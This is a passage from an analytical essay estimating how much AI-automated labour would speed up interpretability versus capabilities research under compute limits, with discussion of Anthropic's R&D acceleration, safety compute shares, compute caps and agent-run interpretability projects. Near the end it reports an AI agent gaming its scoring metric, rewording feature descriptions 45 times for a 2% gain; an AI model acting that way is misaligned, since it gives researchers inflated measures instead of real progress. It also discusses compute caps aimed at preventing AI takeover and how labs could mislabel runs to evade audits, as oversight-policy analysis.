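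They estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. Over the decade, chips became far cheaper per FLOP while salaries did not, and companies bought far more compute per employee. σ is the slope of the line when compute per employee is plotted against the price of labour relative to compute, both on logarithmic scales, and it comes out at 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be good substitutes, and compute would put no ceiling on research.

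Whitfill and Wu also ran the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They define the number of experiments as

E = x · (research compute) / (training compute of frontier models)

where x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this measure, σ comes out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

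An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and the largest training run becomes 100 times larger. A company raises its compute spending per researcher tenfold, so it buys 100 times as much raw compute per researcher. The quantity has risen by 10^2 while the price has fallen by 10^1, so σ = 2. But a frontier-sized experiment needs 100 times the FLOP at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before, and the company buys the same number per researcher. The price has risen tenfold without changing the quantity, so σ = 0.

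The right measure depends on whether researchers need large tests. Whitfill and Wu's definition also rules out Forethought's main reply, because better algorithms make research runs and frontier runs more efficient in the same proportion, which leaves E unchanged. Better extrapolation would raise E. A fixed x doesn't affect their estimate of σ, but if AI researchers could learn from tests ten times smaller than human researchers need, they could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

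The data can't show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every company and year, taken from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, although Forethought thinks the number has fallen. The problem is worst for the second analysis, because it adjusts for training compute and research compute is assumed to be a third of that. Its estimate of σ therefore depends on how headcounts moved with wages and chip prices, and those headcounts include staff who do no research.

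A constant error in the ratio would not distort either result, for example if research had always taken several times as much compute as final training runs, as Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest. Both results would be distorted if the ratio had changed over the years. The headline numbers also understate the uncertainty. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, a 95% interval around −0.10 extends to about 0.72, just including the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

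Theoretical work from 2026 hasn't filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute, which is equivalent to setting α to zero in the CES formula, so its model has no such ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses a shortage mainly of training compute, which would delay the benefits of research even if it didn't slow the research itself.

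### Anthropic's doubled pace

By late 2026 there was evidence from companies where AI systems do a good part of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to one of them, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

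The published evidence is mostly a single index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

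METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that's right, a shortage of experiment compute won't stop capabilities research from speeding up in 2027. But outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding also covers only one year at a company that can buy more chips during that time, whereas Forethought and Epoch AI were arguing about what happens when the supply is fixed.

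*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the production function to work out, in stages, how much labour a doubling implies. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material.

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to more than double their pace to double the total. Had they supplied half of past growth, they would need to improve three times as fast, and had they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's results, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
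2. Researchers need experiment compute as well as labour. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, labour must grow by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally gave a similar figure, about 12 times, for the gain from their internal models. But it's hard to infer much about ρ from either number. With α = 0.5 and no extra compute, 12 times the labour gives a speedup of 3.5 at ρ = 0, 3.0 at ρ = −0.2 and 2.6 at ρ = −0.4. All three fit METR's estimate about equally well. A value of −1 fits badly, because it caps the speedup at 2, and Cotra's calculation puts the speedup in algorithms at 2 to 3. So the evidence counts somewhat against the lowest of the economists' estimates, provided that experiment compute didn't also grow faster than before.

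Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. If AI makes each researcher several times as productive, each one has several times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy compute to match. Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

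In the Cobb-Douglas case, with ρ = 0 and a compute share of 0.45, doubling the pace of research takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed. If compute grows in step with labour, it takes twice as much of each, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that proportion to METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Tadepalli adds that this result doesn't depend on the exact formula, and sees the result as a reason to prefer regulations that restrict research compute.

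Labour has a strict definition in such formulas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers a reported fourfold gain from Anthropic's model Mythos. Taken literally, the claim means that Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely at the time. Staff who report a twelvefold gain may mean something looser, such as how much faster they write code.

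Tadepalli's argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, so figures for the compute it gave to experiments could overturn it. METR's finding about training compute isn't enough to overturn it, because a company can expand its experiments much faster than its final training runs. A larger compute budget wouldn't prove that there is a ceiling, because extra labour makes compute more valuable at any ρ below 1, and a sensible company would buy more of it with or without a ceiling. The argument does mean that Anthropic's doubling is weak evidence about research with a fixed supply of chips.

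The doubling would also be weaker evidence about automation if it came from the introduction of reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models show only one similar jump, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason for the pace since then. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view too.

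### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Pretraining research involves the largest experiments in AI, so it should be the most compute-bound kind of capabilities research. It also has a simple measure of progress, called the loss or log-perplexity. A base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then average this over a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

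In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published this figure for 13 of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common yardstick for safety agreements between companies. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the models hadn't trained on. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

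The delayed arrival of reasoning models can't explain this, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in response, and it also falls over time.

A sevenfold speedup would exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that follows from ρ = −0.4, but OpenAI's chart doesn't by itself refute the manufacturing estimate. The ceiling assumes fixed compute, and loss falls when a company trains a larger model on more text, even if nobody has a new idea. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, predict that each further drop takes more compute than the last, so a steeper fall needs either much more compute or much better methods. To tell which caused the fall, researchers would need the same data plotted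 against training compute, as Raschka would like to see, but OpenAI's chart plots it against dates.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It then trained several larger models in quick succession, using compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from that month as the product of two years of research. On this account, the slope was unusually flat before 2026 and has been unusually steep since, so the ratio of seven exaggerates any lasting change. gw presents this as the default explanation against which others should be judged, without claiming that it is established.

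OpenAI's data fit both gw's explanation and the alternative, that AI researchers caused most of the change. If gw is right, the episode gives some support to the view that compute limits pretraining research, though not in its usual form. Good ideas went unused until larger runs worked, so large runs did hold back progress. But OpenAI had enough chips and lacked a way to make those runs succeed, which more or better researchers might have found sooner. If AI researchers did cause most of the change, then extra labour speeds up pretraining research much more than one would expect from the size of its experiments.

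Other evidence suggests that researchers can find many pretraining improvements with little compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a twelfth of the compute used in the small pretraining test. At that size, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

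Runs this small can't show gains that appear only at scale, such as the growing advantage of transformers that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so 3.7 may be too low for frontier models. The gains from data are large and show up in runs that take about ten chip-hours. A company with plenty of AI researchers and few spare chips could therefore have those researchers work on its training data, and use its large runs to check whether the improvements hold at scale.

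## Calculating the speedup for each field

Suppose capabilities and interpretability research differ only in their compute share. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, sets the share at 0.45 for AI software research. Nobody has measured it for interpretability, so the 0.1 used below is an assumption, meant to describe a field where compute matters but labour matters much more.

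With compute fixed, ten times the labour speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 10^0.55, or 3.5, and interpretability research by a factor of 10^0.9, or 7.9. With a hundred times the labour, the factors are 13 and 63. So by the time capabilities research has made the progress that now takes it a year, interpretability research has made the progress that now takes it 2.2 years with ten times the labour, or 5 years with a hundred times.

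A negative ρ puts a ceiling on both fields:

| ρ | Labour relative to today | Capabilities | Interpretability (assumed share of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 100 times | 13 | 63 |
| −0.4 | 10 times | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| −0.4 | 100 times | 3.9 | 34 |
| −0.4 | Unlimited | 5.7 | 316 |
| −1 | 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| −1 | 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| −1 | Unlimited | 2 | 10 |

The capabilities column uses Greenblatt's share of 0.45 at ρ = 0 and a share of 0.5 in the other rows. Interpretability's ceiling of 316 is far above the 5.7 for capabilities, but interpretability would need about a thousand times today's labour to reach even a third of it. At ten times today's labour, interpretability's speedup is two to three times that of capabilities, whichever ρ is right.

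### Where the assumed share could be wrong

A field's compute share depends on how much faster the field would progress with more compute, which depends in turn on how many experiments its researchers could put to good use. Interpretability's share therefore isn't necessarily low just because a single probe takes little compute. On the hypothetical model, a probe takes two chip-hours and the small pretraining test takes 120. If an interpretability researcher needs 60 probes to learn as much as a capabilities researcher learns from one pretraining test, both researchers need the same amount of compute.

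Spending gives a rough check on the compute share. A team that can choose freely between salaries and compute gets the most research for its money when the fraction it spends on compute equals its compute share. If it spent less than that on compute, moving a dollar from salaries to compute would speed up its work.

If, for illustration, a researcher costs $10,000 a week and a chip-hour costs $2, a compute share of 0.1 means spending about $1,100 a week on compute for each researcher. That buys 560 chip-hours, enough for 280 probes. A share of 0.45 buys about 4,100 chip-hours a week, enough for 34 small pretraining tests. A team that mostly trains probes and steers models could easily work within the lower budget. A team that trains sparse autoencoders on frontier models probably couldn't, because one ten-million-entry dictionary at a single layer takes 14,000 chip-hours, nearly six months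 of one researcher's budget. The check also fails for a team that can't choose its compute budget, since it may spend little on compute only because its employer limits it.

Interpretability might also have a different ρ. Forethought argued that labour replaces compute more easily in AI research than in other industries, and if ρ varies between industries, it may vary between fields of AI research too. ρ could be higher in interpretability because researchers can store a model's activations once and keep analysing them, so with extra labour they can learn more from the same forward passes. But they are less able to reduce their compute use by switching to smaller models.

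A lower ρ could eventually cancel the advantage of a low share. If interpretability has a share of 0.1 and a ρ of −1, it can never go faster than 10 times today's pace. If capabilities research has a share of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.2, its limit is 32 times today's pace. With ten times the labour, interpretability would speed up 5.3 times and capabilities research 2.8 times. Capabilities research would overtake interpretability once labour had grown about 800-fold.

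When ρ is negative, compute's share also rises as labour grows, because the extra researchers make compute the scarcer input. At ρ = −0.4, a share that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.22 after a tenfold increase in labour and 0.41 after a hundredfold increase. At 0.41, interpretability would be nearly as sensitive to compute as Greenblatt assumes AI software research is today.

The questions may also come to need more compute, as they did when the parameter-decomposition team moved from toy models to real ones. If AI researchers quickly answer every question that takes only a few forward passes, the remaining ones will need bigger dictionaries, longer transcripts and more retraining. At a compute share of 0.3, 10 times the labour gives 5 times the progress, and 100 times the labour gives 25 times the progress.

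### When part of the field needs training

Some interpretability work trains the model under study, and for that work the capabilities share of 0.45 is a more natural assumption. The figure used here for this work's share of the field, 30%, is also an assumption. The field's overall speedup also depends on how the two kinds of work combine.

If they are separate projects, their contributions add up. Ten times the labour gives 0.7 × 7.9 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 6.6 times the progress, not much below the original 7.9.

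If every project needs both work on a fixed model and work that involves training, the kind that speeds up less limits how much faster the whole project can go. For example, a ten-week project might have seven weeks of fixed-model work and three weeks of training work. With ten times the labour, the seven weeks shrink to 0.88 weeks and the three weeks to 0.85. The project then takes 1.7 weeks, which is 5.8 times faster, and training work takes up about half of that time. With a hundred times the labour, the project goes 29 times faster, and training work takes up two-thirds of the time.

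| Part of the field that needs training | How the work fits together | Speedup with 10 times the labour | Speedup with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.9 | 63 |
| 30% | Separate projects | 6.6 | 48 |
| 30% | Both in every project | 5.8 | 29 |
| 50% | Separate projects | 5.7 | 38 |
| 50% | Both in every project | 4.9 | 21 |
| All | – | 3.5 | 13 |

The effect on the ceiling is much larger. At ρ = −0.4 and a share of 0.5, the training work can never go more than 5.7 times faster, so three weeks of it still take nearly four days. With unlimited labour, the whole project goes only 18 times faster, compared with 316 times faster without the training work.

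For safety purposes, the case where every project needs both is probably more realistic, because running many more probes can't replace testing a detector of hidden motives if nobody has trained the models needed for the test.

### When the supply of compute changes

So far the calculation has held compute fixed, and interpretability's advantage depends on that. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute for them. If compute and labour both grow tenfold in both fields, both fields go ten times faster and the gap disappears. If compute only doubles while labour grows tenfold, capabilities research goes 4.8 times faster and interpretability 8.5 times faster. Interpretability's speedup is then 1.8 times that of capabilities research, compared with 2.2 times when compute is fixed.

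A company can also move compute from one field to the other. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company tracks how much of its AI research AI systems perform, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one reason for tracking compute is that outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research. That could make it useful in any agreement to slow AI development.

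Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company considers this a conservative estimate because work that improves both safety and capabilities isn't counted as safety research. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content.

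Anthropic warns against treating the 6% as a measure of how much effort it puts into safety, since safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. This is a version of the claim that interpretability experiments need less compute, but it covers safety research as a whole and gives no figure. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, and its share of the compute is unknown.

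The reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. 凤凰网 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. If 凤凰网 is right, safety's share of compute is twice as large within AI-driven research as it is across all research. That might happen if safety research uses a lot of AI labour and relatively few large experiments, so it would be weak evidence that safety research has a low compute share. If EconoTimes is right, the figure isn't evidence about how the two fields differ.

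Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate on slowing down, and plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor them. EconoTimes reports that the company has discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

### What doubling the safety budget would cost

To double safety's 6%, Anthropic would have to reduce the other 94% of its research compute to 88%, a cut of about 6%. By Greenblatt's formula, if all of that compute had been going to capabilities research, the new pace would be

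(88/94)^0.45 = 0.97

times the old one. Capabilities research would slow down by about 3%, and a year's progress would take 11 more days.

The formula could be too optimistic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, E is experiment compute, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find. The paper makes this assumption because it's plausible and keeps the model simple. If λ = 1, cutting E by 6% slows progress by 6%, so a year's progress takes about 25 extra days. For a heavily automated company with a hundred times today's labour, the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 gives a slowdown of 5.5%.

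The benefit to interpretability also depends on its assumed compute share. Doubling its experiment compute speeds it up by 7% if the share is 0.1 and by 37% if the share is 0.45. So if the original argument is right that interpretability needs little compute, the field gains less from extra experiment compute than from additional or better researchers. But once those researchers are AI systems, the company can use the extra chips to run more of them, and doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of research.

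The compute could all come from customers instead of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares the two options. In its model's starting allocation, customers get 45% of compute and safety gets 5%, so doubling the safety share this way would take 11% of customers' compute.

Capabilities then arrive on the same dates as before. Taking the compute from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but prolongs the dangerous period at each level of capability. It also makes customers wait longer for better models. Which source harms customers less therefore depends on how much they would gain once the most advanced models are finished.

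In the paper's simulations, a company gives safety research extra compute early on that would otherwise have served customers. This lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured either.

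A larger reallocation would slow capabilities research more. The LessWrong user ptd (2026) proposes in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies commit in advance to giving safety 25% of their compute once their models reach a set score on an index of capabilities. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital costs. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to 25%, its capabilities research would slow down by about 10% under Greenblatt's formula.

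### When compute is scarce

A small budget is easy to increase but also easy to cut. If Anthropic moved half of safety's 6% to capabilities research, capabilities research would speed up by only 1.4%. Safety research would slow down by 7% at a compute share of 0.1 and by 27% at a share of 0.45.

Even the 27% may be too low, because the formula assumes that researchers with less compute can always run proportionally fewer experiments. The large mixture of experts described earlier fills nearly 80 chips, so a team with 40 can't run it. The team would have to wait until enough chips were free or study a smaller model.

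This matters more if chips become harder to get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. A company with customers waiting and a competitor to keep up with has good reasons to take chips from the team where the cut would reduce revenue least.

There is little public evidence on how safety teams get their compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. This is only one team, but OpenAI's promise to it was unusually large and public.

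When compute is scarce, low-compute experiments have an advantage because they can run between larger jobs. A probe might need a few chips for under an hour, while a pretraining run needs thousands of chips for weeks. Researchers can therefore continue some interpretability work on leftover capacity, but they can't train a full set of dictionaries or repeat a large part of a training run that way.

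### How a cap on capabilities compute would treat interpretability

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to move compute out of capabilities research on purpose, to slow down AI progress. Their plan has four steps:

1. A company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. People and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
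3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

The company then keeps capabilities work below an agreed share of its compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to adopt stronger policies.

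By Greenblatt's formula, cutting capabilities compute from 64% to 19% would slow capabilities research by 42% if labour stayed the same. Labour would fall too, because the capped category includes the compute for AI systems that work on capabilities. If AI systems did all the work and their number fell in proportion to compute, the slowdown would be 70%. Other research would have 2.75 times as much compute. The extra compute alone would speed up interpretability by 11% at a share of 0.1 or 58% at 0.45, and by more if some of it went to extra AI researchers.

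Whether interpretability gets any of this depends on how the company classifies it. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic similarly leaves such work out of its 6%.

The cap would not cover a probe that looks for deception in a finished model, but it would cover a method that reads a model's intermediate layers to get better answers from it, even though both use the same kind of measurement. Retraining a model on altered data to find out what made it sycophantic is harder to classify. The researcher wants an explanation, but the experiment consists of filtering data and training on the result. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among the main examples of capabilities work. A company could easily describe an ordinary search for better training data as a study of where behaviours come from.

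*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers two principles for such cases. The first is that it is better to count harmless work as capabilities work than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. The second is that it doesn't much matter how a company classifies activities that use very little compute. The paper also suggests dropping the exemption for narrow safety work as one option if the rules prove too hard to apply.

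Under these principles, probes hardly matter, because each takes two chip-hours and even 10,000 of them use only 20,000. The disputes would be over the minority of interpretability projects that use a lot of compute, such as a suite of dictionaries that takes a million chip-hours or a comparison that repeats part of a training run. If auditors count doubtful cases as capabilities work, those projects would have to compete with capabilities experiments for compute under the cap. A rule meant to favour safety research could then leave interpretability researchers with plenty of compute for probes but very little for finding out which training data caused a problem.

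Exempting all interpretability research would give companies a strong incentive to relabel capabilities runs as interpretability. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error in the published figures to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire share for non-capabilities research in their example, which is 4% before the cap. They also suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. This would usually select large training runs, where a false label does the most damage, and rarely select small projects such as training a probe.

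Besides a cap on compute, a deployment lag could slow capabilities research by requiring companies to use models several months old for AI research. elifland and romeo (2026) compare the two policies in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They judge the cap to be about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

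The two policies could affect interpretability very differently, because a lag reduces labour. Suppose that a lag covers both fields and halves the research labour that AI systems can supply to each. With the compute shares assumed above, capabilities research slows down by 32% and interpretability by 46%. Halving the experiment compute of both fields instead slows capabilities research by 27% and interpretability by 7%. If interpretability does need little compute, a lag that didn't exempt it would slow down safety work more than the capabilities research it was meant to delay.

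## Checking the estimate against automated projects

The speedups calculated so far depend partly on an assumed compute share for interpretability. Several teams have now had AI agents do interpretability or capabilities research and have published some of the costs. Their projects are small, but they show what compute is used for when agents do the research.

### A three-part audit

The compute for a project with AI researchers has three parts:

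1. Experiment compute, for trials such as training a small model or collecting activations.
2. Researcher inference compute, for the AI systems that do the research.
3. Validation compute, for checking whether a promising result is real by repeating it with other random seeds, on new data or on the model people care about.

Validation compute is part of experiment compute, but the estimate should list it separately because one check can use more compute than hundreds of trials. A company-wide figure such as Anthropic's disputed 12% can't replace a count for each project because it combines many projects.

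If the number of AI researchers rises tenfold, trials and inference also rise about tenfold, while validation rises with the number of results worth checking. Whichever budget runs out first limits the project. If it is the budget for trials, the project is compute-bound in the usual sense. If it is the budget for inference, the project needs AI researchers that take less compute to run. If it is the budget for validation, extra AI researchers mostly add unconfirmed results.

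### Claude's work on sparse autoencoders

The clearest case is *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post from March 2026. An independent researcher gave Claude Opus 4.6 a benchmark for SAEs, told it to raise the score, and left it running overnight. The software repeated one instruction, and each time Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report.

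The benchmark doesn't use a language model. It uses a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features, and makes them hard to separate by having some overlap, occur together or belong to one another. Because the true features are known, the benchmark can measure directly whether an SAE has found them. Its main score is F1, which combines precision P (how often a dictionary entry is right when it is active) and recall R (how many of the feature's real appearances it catches):

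F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best existing SAE design scored 0.88. A probe trained on the correct labels scored 0.97, which looked like the maximum possible. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher.

The most original change in Claude's design came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that the researcher had never heard of. An ordinary SAE scores every dictionary entry once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Claude's version rebuilds the activation from those entries, subtracts the result from the original, and encodes the remainder. It then adds 0.3 times the resulting scores to the first scores and chooses again. The design also had four smaller changes, some of which came from options already in the researcher's code and one of which was the researcher's own idea.

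Training one SAE on this benchmark takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so Claude could have completed at most 108 runs if the GPU ran continuously for 36 hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that GPU time costs $72. The post doesn't include the price of running Claude, but agents in a later Anthropic study cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, running Claude for 36 hours would cost $144.

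Validation costs far more. The researcher found that properly testing whether a single change helps on SAEs for real language models can easily cost over $1,000. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so the tests have to use indirect measures, which are noisy and sometimes give conflicting results. Each comparison therefore needs several random seeds at several levels of sparsity.

A little statistics shows why that adds up. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation s, and a change improves the average by δ. For the improvement to be twice its standard error, each version needs about

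n = 8 (s/δ)²

runs. If the gain is as large as the noise, that means eight SAEs with the change and eight without. At three sparsity levels the total is 48, and $1,000 would pay for only about ten chip-hours on each. If the gain is half as large as the noise, the test needs 192 SAEs.

| Part of the SAE project | Estimated cost | With ten times the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the synthetic benchmark | $72 | $720 |
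| Running Claude | $144 | $1,440 |
| Validating five changes on language models | Over $5,000 | Over $50,000 |

The last figure assumes that ten times as many agents would find ten times as many changes worth testing. But validation already limited progress with one agent, and the researcher's attempts to confirm the gains had been inconclusive. The extra encoding step seemed to break SAEs on language models at the strength Claude had chosen, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to tell from noise. The researcher's own idea, sorting dictionary entries by how often they are active, was almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would take many more training runs.

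So a cheap stand-in moves most of the cost from discovery to validation. By the figures above, finding each change cost about $43 and checking it costs $1,000. If one change in five works on language models, each confirmed improvement costs about $5,200. Halving the cost of the search would reduce that total by only 2%, while a benchmark whose winning changes worked on language models twice as often would halve it. The researcher therefore planned to use a set of synthetic models with different properties next, so that Claude couldn't tailor a design to just one.

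Some ideas take less compute to validate. A reader who had agents work on the same benchmark reported an F1 of 0.989 from a method that drops any active entry whose removal wouldn't harm the reconstruction. The method works on an already trained SAE, so testing it on a language model needs no new training. The reader hadn't run that test either.

Capabilities research has the same structure when researchers try ideas on small models and confirm them on large ones. SAE research has it too, even though it leaves the language model's weights unchanged, because the SAE itself must be trained. Training one large dictionary at one layer of a frontier model would cost about $28,000 at the same chip price, not counting repeats.

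### Agents that only run the model

Explaining the features of a trained SAE takes only forward passes, and agents can do much of the work. InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used on sparse models, also works on SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Its supervising agent passes requests to one agent that looks for features and another that explains them.

A user might ask for features related to Spanish. The first agent runs the model on prompts in several languages, groups prompts with similar activations, and tests which features are more active in one group than in the rest. It corrects for the number of features tested and discards small differences. A language model then screens the remaining features and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

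The second agent starts with a description of a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs all 24 through the model, scores the description on seven measures, and revises the description where it scored worst. If two quite different descriptions do equally well, the agent reports that the feature probably has more than one meaning. In one case, the first description was about technology and troubleshooting, but the revised ones correctly said that the feature responded to informal French.

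Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The agent revised each description up to four times. With four revisions, if all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, so these rates are weak evidence that the system works. The individual cases and the tests on new prompts are better evidence.

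The experiments use very little compute compared with the agent that runs them. With 20 tokens in each prompt, testing five descriptions on the hypothetical model from earlier (10^11 active parameters) takes 120 forward passes, or about 5×10^14 FLOP. If the agent is an equally large model and processes 60,000 tokens, it uses 1.2×10^16 FLOP, about 25 times as much.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne give actual prices for a similar agent. They began with Delphi, a widely used tool for having a language model label features. They checked 50 of its descriptions by hand and judged 19 faulty. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the text before a token when the feature was about which token comes next.

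The researchers then built an agent from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could test its own descriptions of features in Gemma 2 2B. For each description, it wrote examples meant to activate the feature, examples meant not to, and difficult cases meant to prove the description wrong. It could also strengthen a feature while Gemma generated text and see what changed. The agent used activations collected over 30 million tokens, and collecting them would take one chip roughly ten minutes.

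On 27 features, the agent's descriptions scored 81.6% on average, Delphi's scored 83.8%, and those by human interpretability researchers scored 67.6%. The scores measure how well a language model can use each description to predict where the feature will be active, and the model does better with short descriptions than with careful ones. Delphi described one feature as "so far", which scored 97.5% on predicting which sentences activate it. A human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The agent learned little from its extra tests because it kept rewording its descriptions to raise this score. For one feature, it rephrased its answer 45 times to gain 2%.

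The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. For an SAE with millions of features this becomes a large sum:

| Features | One description each, no tests | Agent at $0.39 | Agent at $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $800 | $390,000 | $1.7 million |
| 10 million | $8,000 | $3.9 million | $17 million |
| 30 million | $24,000 | $12 million | $51 million |
| 800 million | $640,000 | $310 million | $1.4 billion |

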